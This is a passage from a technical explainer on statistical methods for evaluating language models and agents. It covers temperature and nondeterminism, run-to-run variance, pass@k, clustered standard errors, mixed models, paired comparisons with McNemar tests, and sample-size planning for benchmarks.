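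Lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, looks like an even simpler solution. At temperature 1, the model picks each token with the probability it has computed. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token, so in principle its answers are deterministic and the answer noise is zero.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. For example, a model might take a true/false test on which its probability p of answering correctly at temperature 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, it would always answer correctly where p was above a half and always incorrectly elsewhere. The variance of p would rise from 1/12 to 1/4, tripling the part of the total variance that repeated answers can't remove. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 at either temperature. Lowering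 the temperature therefore doesn't reduce the total variance, and it turns answer noise, which the evaluator could have averaged away, into question noise.

Changing the temperature can also change the quantity being estimated. In Miller's second example, the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, and setting the temperature to 0 raises the expected score from 67% to 75%. But Bjarnason and colleagues measured a drop for one agent, based on the model DeepSWE-preview, which solved 31.4% of problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. For the Devstral-2 agent, lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0 made no clear difference. An evaluator should use the temperature at which people will use the model.

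In practice, even temperature 0 doesn't make the answers identical. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, trace this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the hardware and on which other users' requests the server is processing at the time. Usually the difference is too small to matter. But if the next word in a recipe could be "eggs" with a probability of 0.500 or "butter" with 0.499, a tiny change can make "butter" more likely. The model then writes "butter" and continues the recipe from there.

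*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that accuracy at temperature 0 varied across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Higher numerical precision reduced the variation but required more computation. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, includes an accidental repeat test. Two of its configurations differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt, so their first attempts should have matched, but at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail.

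### How much scores change between runs

The variation is easiest to see on short tests. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on three mathematics benchmarks, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random choice of tokens. Two of the benchmarks come from school contests. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24, which has 30 problems, and by up to 13 on AMC'23, which has 40. The paper describes variation of 5 to 15 points as a standard deviation, but it is more plausibly a range. Independent answers to 30 questions can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, and the largest in the paper's table of AIME'24 results over ten runs is 8.9.

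One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small, which would reduce the answer noise to about 1.5 points. The standard error for a claim about other contest problems, however, would fall only from 8.3 points to 6.9. The same model averaged 22.3% on the following year's AIME. A new draw of 30 questions could easily produce a gap that large, though the second contest may also have been harder.

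Hardware also appeared to affect scores. When Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated their tests on five computer clusters, the average on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Some of this difference comes from randomness in the answers that remains after averaging, since five averages of ten runs each would typically spread over four or five points by chance. The evidence for a separate hardware effect is therefore weaker than it would seem from the 8-point difference alone.

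Agents have more opportunities to diverge, because each action affects what they see next. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts at the SWE-Bench-Verified problems, using three models, two *scaffolds* (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and two temperatures. In each of the 12 configurations, the best of ten runs scored between 2.2 and 6.0 points higher than the worst. Temperature 0 did not reduce the variation. In two runs at that setting, the agent wrote the same first 93 tokens and then worded its plan slightly differently. In one run it searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

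The computer an agent works on can also change its score. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, with six different limits on memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Raising the limits to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes and hardly changed the score. Raising them further let the agent use methods that needed more memory, such as installing large software libraries. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

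Much of this isn't noise in the sense used above, despite the title. A strict memory limit lowers the score on every run, so averaging more runs only gives a more precise estimate of performance under that limit. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed resources and the point at which the system stops a task, and that evaluators spread their runs over several days. It advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agent leaderboards until the configurations are known to match.

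### What the average hides about consistency

Suppose one model always solves half the items in a benchmark and never solves the others, while a second model solves every item half the time. Both average 50%, and both have a variance of 1/4 per item in a single run. This variance is all question noise for the first model and all answer noise for the second. With eight attempts at every item, the first model succeeds on all eight for 50% of items and at least once on the same 50%. The second succeeds on all eight for 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, of items and at least once on 99.6%.

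Two measures capture these differences. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over items, or E[1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]. *All-k-succeed*, often written pass^k, is the probability that every one of k attempts succeeds, or E[pᵏ]. With k = 1, both equal ordinary accuracy.

The obvious way to estimate them is to replace p with the observed share of successes, but this is biased, because the average of a power isn't the power of the average. If a model makes m attempts at an item and c succeed, the unbiased estimates for that item are

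pass@k: 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

all-k-succeed: C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The fraction in the first line is the chance that k attempts picked from the m would all be failures, and the fraction in the second is the chance that they would all be successes. Both require m to be at least k.

With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. The naive calculation, 1 − 0.7⁵, gives 83% and is too low on average. With 8 successes in 10, the estimated chance that all five attempts succeed is 56/252, or 22%, while the naive 0.8⁵ gives 33% and is too high on average. Either measure is then averaged over the items, and for a claim about new items, the standard error is calculated from the spread of the item estimates, as before.

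Real agents fall between the two imaginary models. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, on one scaffold, solved an average of 34.4% of problems per attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of problems at least once and 15.5% every time. If every problem had been equally hard for it, the last two figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. If its results had never varied between attempts, both would have been 34.4%.

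The right measure depends on the use. pass@k suits tasks where a program or proof checker can recognise a correct answer, so failed attempts only waste time. All-k-succeed is more relevant to an agent that issues refunds, since nobody will run it five times and keep the best result. A high pass@k is undesirable if success means producing a harmful answer, because a determined user can keep trying.

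### The Princeton study of agent reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026), examines whether agents have become more consistent as they have become more accurate. The first version covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the conference version covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. The group left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 if users could set it.

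For a task with a success rate of p̂ over the five runs, the outcome consistency is (2p̂ − 1)². It is 1 if all five runs agree, even if they all fail, 0.36 if four agree and 0.04 if three do. The model's score is the average over tasks. Since (2p̂ − 1)² equals 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), it measures answer noise, reversed so that higher is better.

The group corrected this formula after readers found a mistake. The earlier version, which still appears in Princeton University's *Methodology*, divides the variance between runs by p̂(1 − p̂), subtracts that ratio from 1 and replaces any negative result with 0. With five runs, the ratio is about 1.25 whenever the results are mixed, so a task with four successes scored 0, the same as one with three. The measure was in effect the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. Consistency scores from the first version aren't comparable with the corrected ones.

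In the corrected version, outcome consistency is still low or modest for all the models, and recent ones do not reliably improve on both τ-bench and GAIA. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task, so their runs vary more. Overall reliability also covers robustness to changes in wording and how well a model's confidence predicts its success. It improved only slightly over 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

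Although a model that is always right is also always consistent, the group argues that consistency needs separate attention because current agents are far from that point, and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Its measure partly depends on accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy must have a consistency of at least 0.64, while one with 50% can score anywhere from 0 to 1, so comparisons are most informative between models of similar accuracy. The evidence is also limited to two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and one scaffold per benchmark.

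Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to make several runs per task a basic requirement. NIST's draft lists the number of runs as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty. The draft's treatment is reasonable for estimating generalised accuracy, because an evaluator with plenty of unused questions does better to ask each one once than to repeat some of them. But one run per task provides no evidence about consistency, however many tasks there are.

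## Questions that come in groups

Model A's interval of 72.3% to 79.7% depends on the assumption that its 500 questions are unrelated, but many benchmarks contain related questions. Reading tests such as DROP and RACE include several questions about each passage, and MGSM, a test of school mathematics, includes each problem in ten languages. People who test behaviour often write a few templates and generate hundreds of prompts from them. Others score each turn of a conversation and get dozens of scores from it.

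A *cluster* is a group of related questions whose scores tend to rise and fall together. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong, so a fifth question about the same passage adds less information than a first question about a new one. The usual standard error gives both equal weight, so it is too small.

### The clustered standard error

The variance of a sum of scores is the sum of their variances plus the covariances between all pairs of scores. The usual formula leaves out the covariances, which are zero for unrelated items. Miller restores them for items in the same cluster:

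SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

Here SE is the usual standard error, n is the total number of items, s_ic is the score on item i of cluster c, and s̄ is the overall average. The triple sum covers every pair of different items within each cluster. A pair increases the variance if both scores are above the average or both are below it, and decreases it if they are on opposite sides. If the items are unrelated, these contributions roughly cancel, leaving the usual standard error. If all the items in a cluster always get the same score, the cluster counts as a single observation.

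The formula comes from the social sciences, where researchers sample whole schools or villages. It requires clusters to be independent of each other, but it allows any pattern of dependence within a cluster, as MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) explain in *Cluster-Robust Inference*.

Apart from the small difference between n and n − 1, the formula is the same as

SE_clustered = (1/n) √( Σ_c D_c² )

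where D_c is the total score in cluster c minus the total that the cluster would have at the overall average. Suppose model A's 500 questions come from 100 passages with five questions each. It gets all five right on 50 passages, four on 20, three on 10, two on 10 and none on the last 10, which makes 380 in all. At 76% accuracy a passage would have 3.8 correct answers, so the values of D_c are 1.2, 0.2, −0.8, −1.8 and −3.8. Their squares over the 100 passages add up to 256, of which 91.2 comes from the individual scores and 164.8 from the pairs. The standard error is √256 / 500, or 3.2 points instead of 1.9, and the 95% interval runs from 69.7% to 82.3%.

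### The design effect

The *design effect* is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. For clusters of m items each, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the within-cluster correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. Zhou and colleagues' factor for repeated answers is the same formula, with each question as a cluster of answers. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent items that would give an equally precise average. In the example above, the design effect is 256 / 91.2, or 2.8. The correlation is therefore about 0.45, and the 500 questions are worth about 178 independent ones.

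Even a weak correlation matters in large clusters. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for clusters of 10 prompts and 3.4 for clusters of 25, where the effective sample is only 29% of the nominal one. When cluster sizes differ, Anglin suggests using the average size for m as a reasonable approximation. This understates the design effect if a few clusters are very large. With ten clusters of 99 items and ten of one, the average size is 50, but the variance depends on the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen item belongs to, which is about 98.

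Miller measured both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last two columns below are calculated from the ratio of the two errors and the average cluster size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Usual SE | Clustered SE | Implied correlation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 0.28 | about 700 |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 0.54 | about 1,000 |
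| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.09 | about 2,900 |

RACE-H, the high-school part of RACE, has about a third as many questions as DROP but provides nearly three times as much information. DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H only three or four, and this difference in cluster size would account for most of the contrast. With DROP's correlation and RACE-H's cluster size, the standard error would rise by a factor of about 1.5, compared with the measured 3.05 for DROP and 1.10 for RACE-H. The rest comes from the difference in correlation, although the estimate of 0.54 for DROP is probably too high if some passages have many more questions than others. Miller doesn't explain why the correlations differ. DROP's may be higher because its questions require counting and arithmetic with the facts in a passage, so a model that has trouble with one set of facts gets several questions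 wrong.

An effective sample size applies only to the quantity it was calculated for. In an experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), 1,000 rows of clustered data were worth about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile. An evaluator who has calculated an effective sample size for accuracy therefore can't reuse it for the refusal rate.

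### Templates and conversations

Clustering can be just as strong in tests of behaviour. *Who Gets Named* (2026) examines when language models name individuals in answers that cite sources. It uses 2,400 answers, an average of 20 per prompt, and the correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258. The design effect was 5.9, so the sample average was only as precise as one from 407 independent answers.

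In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance from 118 expert rules. For the 5,180 questions in their clustering analysis, they report a within-rule correlation of about 0.90 and an effective sample size of about 130. These figures are hard to reconcile with how much they report accuracy varying between rules. For a model with 75% accuracy, a correlation of 0.90 would require a between-rule standard deviation of about 41 points, but the average standard deviation they report is 22. That implies a correlation nearer 0.26 and an effective sample size of about 400. The 95% interval would then be about ±4 points, compared with ±7.5 in the paper and ±1.2 if one treats the questions as independent.

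*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) uses a *cluster bootstrap* for conversations, which resamples whole conversations and keeps each one's turns together, so the spread of the results includes the dependence between turns. In a collection of counselling dialogues, resampling whole recordings instead of single utterances widened the intervals for 24 correlations between pairs of measurements by a median factor of 1.725, equivalent to losing about two thirds of the sample. In Schessl's own data, 30 of the 65 associations that had seemed significant failed a test that allowed for dependence. Those data came from only four users, one of whom supplied 79% of the turns. On three other public collections, the tests with and without this allowance largely agreed, so the size of the problem has to be measured for each dataset.

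*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Arena, where people compare answers from two chatbots. Clustering the votes by prompt left the standard errors practically unchanged, because hardly any prompt appears twice.

### Choosing the cluster

The cluster should be the unit that an evaluator would redraw when repeating the sampling. *GYROval* cites a result by Alberto Abadie and colleagues that the sampling procedure determines the right clustering, and that correlation between scores alone does not justify clustering. Someone rebuilding MGSM would choose new problems and translate them into the same ten languages, so the cluster is a problem together with all its translations. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) likewise resamples source conversations and keeps the ten language versions of each one together. A claim about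 languages in general would instead rest on a sample of only ten languages.

Subject areas usually aren't clusters in this sense, even though scores differ between them, because a new version of a general knowledge test would cover the same subjects. Relatedness between questions adds no sampling error to benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed.

When groups are nested, the evaluator should cluster at the highest level that was sampled independently. If a test samples books at random, with several passages per book and several answers per question, the book is the cluster. Standard errors clustered by book also account for dependence between passages, questions and answers within the same book.

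An answer can also belong to two overlapping groups. A dataset in *Framing the Narrative* (2026) combines 116 survey questions with up to 2,700 biographical profiles, so each answer shares a question with some answers and a profile with others. Two-way clustering accounts for both by adding the variance from clustering by question to the variance from clustering by profile, then subtracting the part counted twice. Large effects there, such as ideology, remained statistically significant after this correction, but several small ones for race and age did not.

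Clustering also affects which questions to run on a limited budget. Taking one question from each of DROP's 588 passages gives 588 independent questions, while the same number of questions from 36 complete passages would give only about as much precision as 63 independent ones. Miller recommends sampling complete clusters to estimate the variance for planning, since a single question per passage provides no information about the correlation within passages. He also recommends reporting the number of clusters beside the number of questions.

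### When clusters are few

The clustered formula estimates the variance from the cluster totals, so its reliability depends mainly on the number of clusters. A test with 1,000 questions on ten passages has only ten clusters, which is a small sample. With only one passage, the formula gives a standard error of zero, because the scores' deviations from their average always add up to zero.

A common correction multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters, and replaces 1.96 with the corresponding value from the t-distribution. For ten clusters, that value is 2.26, and the two changes together make the interval about a fifth wider. They help, but MacKinnon and colleagues warn that coverage can still differ greatly from 95%. *GYROval* gives a rule of thumb of at least about 50 clusters, while *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) quotes 42 and suggests 20 may be enough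 if the clusters are equal in size. Unequal clusters require more.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the clustered formula by adding clusters to their simulation of tests with 3 to 100 questions. For each simulated model, they drew an overall accuracy θ at random between 0 and 1 and a number d from a Gamma(1, 1) distribution. They drew each cluster's accuracy from a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution, which has mean θ, and the model answered each question in the cluster correctly with that probability. A smaller d makes the clusters' accuracies differ more.

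In small samples, the clustered intervals contained θ less often than they should, as did the usual, Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, which ignore the clusters. Only a Bayesian method that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. The simulation is demanding because its within-cluster correlation, 1/(1 + d), averages about 0.6, which is twice the figure for MGSM and slightly above the one for DROP.

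The Bayesian method works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the distributions above, which serve as the prior.
2. For each pair, calculate the probability of the observed number of correct answers in every cluster, using the beta-binomial distribution, and multiply these probabilities together.
3. Resample the values of θ with these products as weights.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resampled values as the 95% interval.

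The simulation favoured this method because its data came from the same distributions, so Bowyer and colleagues repeated it with other distributions of θ and with θ fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. Coverage stayed close to the target. Those checks changed the accuracies but not the distribution of d, so they provide less evidence about tests where the correlation is consistently weak. The calculation takes a fraction of a second. On benchmarks with thousands of questions, few of the 10,000 pairs would fit the data well, but the clustered formula is usually adequate there if there are also many clusters.

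### Mixed models

A *mixed model* describes where the variation in scores comes from, instead of only correcting the standard error for it. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, writes the score of language model m on item i in cluster c as

s = μ + α_m + u_c + δ_i + ε

The overall average is μ, and α_m is how far model m is above or below it. The α's are *fixed effects*, unknown numbers that the analyst wants to estimate for these particular models. The cluster effect u_c is positive for an easy passage and negative for a hard one, and δ_i works the same way for an item within its passage. Both are *random effects*. The analyst treats them as draws from normal distributions with mean zero and estimates the variances, τ² for clusters and σ² for items. The remaining noise is ε.

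Two items in the same cluster share u_c, so their scores have covariance τ². If this covariance is the same in every cluster, the mixed model and Miller's formula give the same standard error on average. Miller's formula remains valid when the questions on some passages are much more closely related than those on others, whereas the mixed model uses one pooled covariance for every passage.

A sum of effects can exceed 1 or fall below 0, which makes no sense for a probability. The logistic form avoids this by applying the sum to the log-odds of a correct answer:

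log( p / (1 − p) ) = μ + α_m + u_c + δ_i

This is a *generalised linear mixed model*, or GLMM. Suppose a model has a 76% chance of correctly answering an item of average difficulty, a log-odds of 1.15. On a passage with u_c = −1, the log-odds fall to 0.15 and the chance to 54%. With u_c = 1, the chance rises to 90%. An easy passage raises the chance by less than a hard one lowers it, so the model's average accuracy isn't 76%. If the random effects have a combined standard deviation of 2, the average is only about 68%. To report generalised accuracy, the analyst has to average p over the distributions of the random effects.

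Software fits the model by finding the fixed effects and variances that make the observed scores most probable, or by calculating a Bayesian posterior for them. In the R package lme4, the formula for the random effects is (1 | cluster) + (1 | cluster:question). Mandujano Reyes initially left out the question term, and the standard error for differences between models was 1.57 points instead of 1.30. Estimating both terms requires several models or several answers per question.

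### What NIST gained from them

Keller and colleagues applied GLMMs to their 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). On GPQA-Diamond, three methods gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy. The usual formula gave the widest intervals, averaging several runs per question gave narrower ones, and the GLMM gave the narrowest. A GLMM can be more precise because it uses all the models' answers to estimate a single distribution of item difficulty. The gain is real only if that distribution describes the items well, and NIST limits its claim to well-specified models.

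The random effects also give each item an estimated difficulty, which can reveal faulty questions. The chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond, for example, were particularly hard for the models. The variances show what kind of extra data would improve precision. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. In "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, the models were more consistent on each question, and performance differed more between questions. In "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid, answers to the same question varied more. "Formal Fallacies" would therefore benefit more from repeating questions, and "Penguins in a Table" from adding new ones.

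The UK AI Security Institute has built a Bayesian version for evaluations with several levels, which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe in *HiBayES*. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares such models with the cluster bootstrap. On a benchmark for agents, the Bayesian models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This stability is helpful, but the estimates can still be inaccurate, because when data are sparse a Bayesian model pulls estimates towards its prior and the overall average, whether or not those are right.

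### Checking the assumptions

A GLMM of this kind assumes that the random effects follow normal distributions, that scores are independent given these effects, and that an item is equally hard for every language model apart from differences in general ability. The last assumption fails if, for example, one language model is weak only in chemistry. An analyst can plot the estimated difficulties to look for separate groups or extreme items. The analyst can also simulate scores from the fitted GLMM and check whether cluster averages vary as much as in the real data.

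Mandujano Reyes recommends comparing the result with that of the clustered formula, because a difference may mean that correlation varies between clusters. *Who Gets Named* makes a similar comparison with generalised estimating equations, which allow for correlation without assuming that effects are normally distributed.

The variance shares can also overstate or understate the effect of clustering on the standard error. In one of Mandujano Reyes's simulations, clusters accounted for 30% of the variation in difficulty on the log-odds scale, and the clustered standard error was about 1.4 times the usual one. With about 12 questions per cluster, that ratio corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.09 between the 0/1 scores, so using 0.3 in the design effect would have greatly overstated the uncertainty. When 0/1 scores are weakly clustered, the software can estimate both variances as zero,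 as happened in an early version of his simulation. An analyst who sees a variance of zero should therefore calculate the clustered standard error directly.

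## Comparing two models on the same questions

Model B answers the same 500 questions as model A and gets 370 right, so it scores 74% to A's 76%. Computed separately, the 95% intervals are 72.3% to 79.7% for A and 70.2% to 77.8% for B. The test can't distinguish the models here, but the overlap of more than five points between the intervals doesn't justify that conclusion, although many readers would think it does.

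Two 95% intervals of equal width just touch when the scores are 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors apart. If the scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √2 times the standard error of one score, so the difference becomes significant at 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard errors. When the scores differ by an amount between those two values, the intervals overlap even though the difference is significant. If the intervals don't overlap, the difference is always significant, because the standard error of a difference can't exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors.

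Overlap is even less informative when both models answer the same questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reanalysed the results of the top ten models on one leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions. The seventh model scored 61.45% and the eighth 60.54%. Their intervals, 60.6% to 62.3% and 59.7% to 61.4%, overlap for about half their length. But the two models had different results on only 594 questions, with the seventh alone correct on 352 and the eighth alone correct on 242. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 7 times in a million.

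### The paired standard error

For models A and B, the joint results are:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 340 | 40 | 380 |
| A wrong | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Total | 370 | 130 | 500 |

The two models get the same result on 430 of the 500 items, which contribute nothing to the gap. The other 70 are *discordant items*, which one model gets right and the other gets wrong. One model gets 40 of these right and the other gets 30, so the gap is (40 − 30)/500, or 2 percentage points.

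The *paired difference* on an item is A's score minus B's. It is 1 on 40 items, −1 on 30 and 0 on the rest. The average of these differences is the gap, so the general standard error formula applies to them directly. The variance of a paired difference is

Var(s_A − s_B) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B)

The *unpaired* standard error, √(SE_A² + SE_B²), leaves out the covariance between the two models' scores, as if each model had answered a different set of 500 questions. For 0/1 scores, the covariance is the share of questions that both models get right minus the product of their accuracies. Here it is 0.68 − 0.76 × 0.74 = 0.1176. The two variances, 0.1824 and 0.1924, add up to 0.3748, so the unpaired standard error is √(0.3748/500), or 2.7 points. Subtracting twice the covariance leaves 0.1396, so the paired standard error is √(0.1396/500), or 1.7 points. The 95% interval for the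 gap is −3.4 to 7.4 points with the unpaired standard error and −1.3 to 5.3 points with the paired one.

For 0/1 scores there is also a short form:

SE_paired = √( (d − δ²) / n )

where d is the share of discordant items and δ is the gap. With d = 0.14 and δ = 0.02, the result is again 1.7 points.

Each model's answer noise is independent of the other's, so, as Miller shows, the covariance of their scores equals the covariance across questions of their probabilities of answering correctly. Pairing therefore helps to the extent that the same questions are hard for both models. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' scores on popular benchmarks. If the two models' scores have equal variance, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction equal to the correlation. For A and B the correlation is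 0.63. For benchmark accuracy there is no question noise to cancel, so the standard error combines the two models' answer noise without a covariance term.

If questions come in groups, the evaluator can put the paired differences into the clustered formula. Differences may be less clustered than scores, because a hard passage lowers both models' scores. Kotawala tried this with MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as clusters. The median correlation within subjects was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, that gave a design effect of 1.9. For one pair the design effect was 31.5, because the leading model's advantage came from particular subjects. Evaluators usually don't sample subjects, so this correction matters mainly for claims about subjects the test leaves out.

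### McNemar's test and the permutation test

If two models are equally good, each discordant item is as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The psychologist Quinn McNemar based a test on this in 1947. For A and B, the exact version calculates how often 70 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 30:

p = 2 × Σ C(70, k) / 2⁷⁰, summed over k from 40 to 70

The result is about 0.28. This *p-value* is the probability that equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven, not the probability that the models are equally good. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if p is below 0.05.

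An approximate version compares (b − c)²/(b + c) with a chi-squared distribution, where b and c are the two discordant counts. For A and B, it gives a p-value of 0.23. A common correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference between the counts before squaring, brings the p-value back to 0.28. The choice of version can change whether a result near the 0.05 threshold counts as significant. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 10,042 questions, Kotawala found 295 discordant items in favour of one model and 249 in favour of another. The p-value was 0.049 by the approximate test and 0.054 by the exact one. These fall on either side of the threshold but amount to the same evidence. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items, both versions kept the rate of false findings within about one percentage point of 5%, and the exact one detected real differences slightly less often.

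Items with the same result for both models don't count in the comparison, so even a large test can provide very little evidence. Five discordant items can't give a significant result even if all five favour the same model (p = 0.06), while six can (p = 0.03). *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which compares models on medical exam questions, warns that with few discordant items a significant result can depend on a handful of questions.

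McNemar's test requires 0/1 scores. For partial credit, an evaluator can use a *permutation test*. If the models are interchangeable, each item's paired difference is equally likely to have either sign, because swapping the models' names reverses the sign. A computer randomly reverses the signs thousands of times, and the p-value is the share of the resulting averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed average. Chandrahas's library tries every pattern of signs when there are 12 items or fewer. With 0/1 scores, reversing a zero changes nothing and each discordant item is equally likely to favor either model, so the permutation test is the same as the exact McNemar test. When questions are clustered, the evaluator should reverse the signs of a whole cluster together.

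Published scores alone don't contain enough information for any of these tests. If every question B got right was also one that A got right, scores of 76% and 74% would mean 10 discordant items, all in A's favour, and a p-value of 0.002. If the models never failed the same question, there would be 250 discordant items, split 130 to 120, and a p-value of 0.57. Miller therefore recommends publishing the gap, its paired standard error, its interval and the correlation r between the models' scores. From r and the two separate standard errors, a reader can calculate

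SE_paired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B )

In his fictional example, one model leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM, and trails by 2.5 on MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems. The paired intervals for both leads include zero, and only the difference on MATH is significant.

### How many questions a comparison needs

A p-value of 0.28 could mean that A and B are about equally good or that 500 questions are too few to detect the difference. The *power* of a comparison is the probability that it will give a significant result if the true gap has a given size. The *minimum detectable difference* is the smallest true gap for which the power reaches a chosen level, usually 80%.

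An estimated gap is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. 80% of estimates are no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true gap, so for 80% power the true gap must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. For A and B, that is 4.7 points. If A's true advantage is 2 points, a test of this size has only a 22% chance of detecting it. Any significant estimate in A's favor would also exaggerate the advantage, because it would have to be above 3.3 points.

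Miller's formula for the number of items includes repeated answers:

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the gap to detect and α is the accepted rate of false findings, so z_{α/2} is 1.96 for 5%. β is the accepted chance of missing a real gap, so z_β is 0.84 for 20%. ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' probabilities of answering correctly. σ_A² and σ_B² are the models' answer noise, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. Solving for δ gives the minimum detectable difference for a given number of items:

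δ = (z_{α/2} + z_β) × √( (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n )

With one answer per question, the sum of the three variances is the variance of the paired difference, which is 0.1396 for A and B. Detecting a gap of 2 points then requires 7.85 × 0.1396 / 0.02², or about 2,740 questions. With separate questions for each model, it would take about 7,350 per model. The 2-point target comes from the observed gap, which is very uncertain. When planning a real test, the evaluator should choose δ based on what size of gap would affect a decision. Halving δ to 1 point would raise the requirement for the paired test to about 11,000 questions.

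Miller gives an example in which difficulty is spread evenly and next-token probabilities remove the answer noise. He sets ω² at 1/9, finds that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The 1/9 is a slip, because he assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the models, which gives an ω² of 1/12 and lowers the requirement to 727 questions. A value of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. The example's lack of answer noise is a more important limitation. With one sampled answer per question and everything else as in his calculation, the requirement rises from 969 to about 3,900, so 1,000 questions are too few for most tests in which the model reasons in writing.

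He also calculates how much repeated answers help on a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond. Using ten answers per question from each model instead of one lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, or from about 12.9 to about 6.8 if ω² is 1/12. Even with ten answers per question, a test this small will usually miss the gaps of a few points that separate neighbouring models.

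### Planning from the share of discordant items

Before a test, an evaluator rarely knows ω² or the answer noise but can often guess how many results will differ. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, suggest a bound based on the share of discordant items, d:

δ ≤ 2.80 × √(d / n)

It is slightly cautious because it ignores the δ² in the short formula. The table shows some values, in points.

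| Share of discordant items | 164 items | 500 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 14% (A and B) | 8.2 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| 25% | 10.9 | 6.3 | 3.1 |

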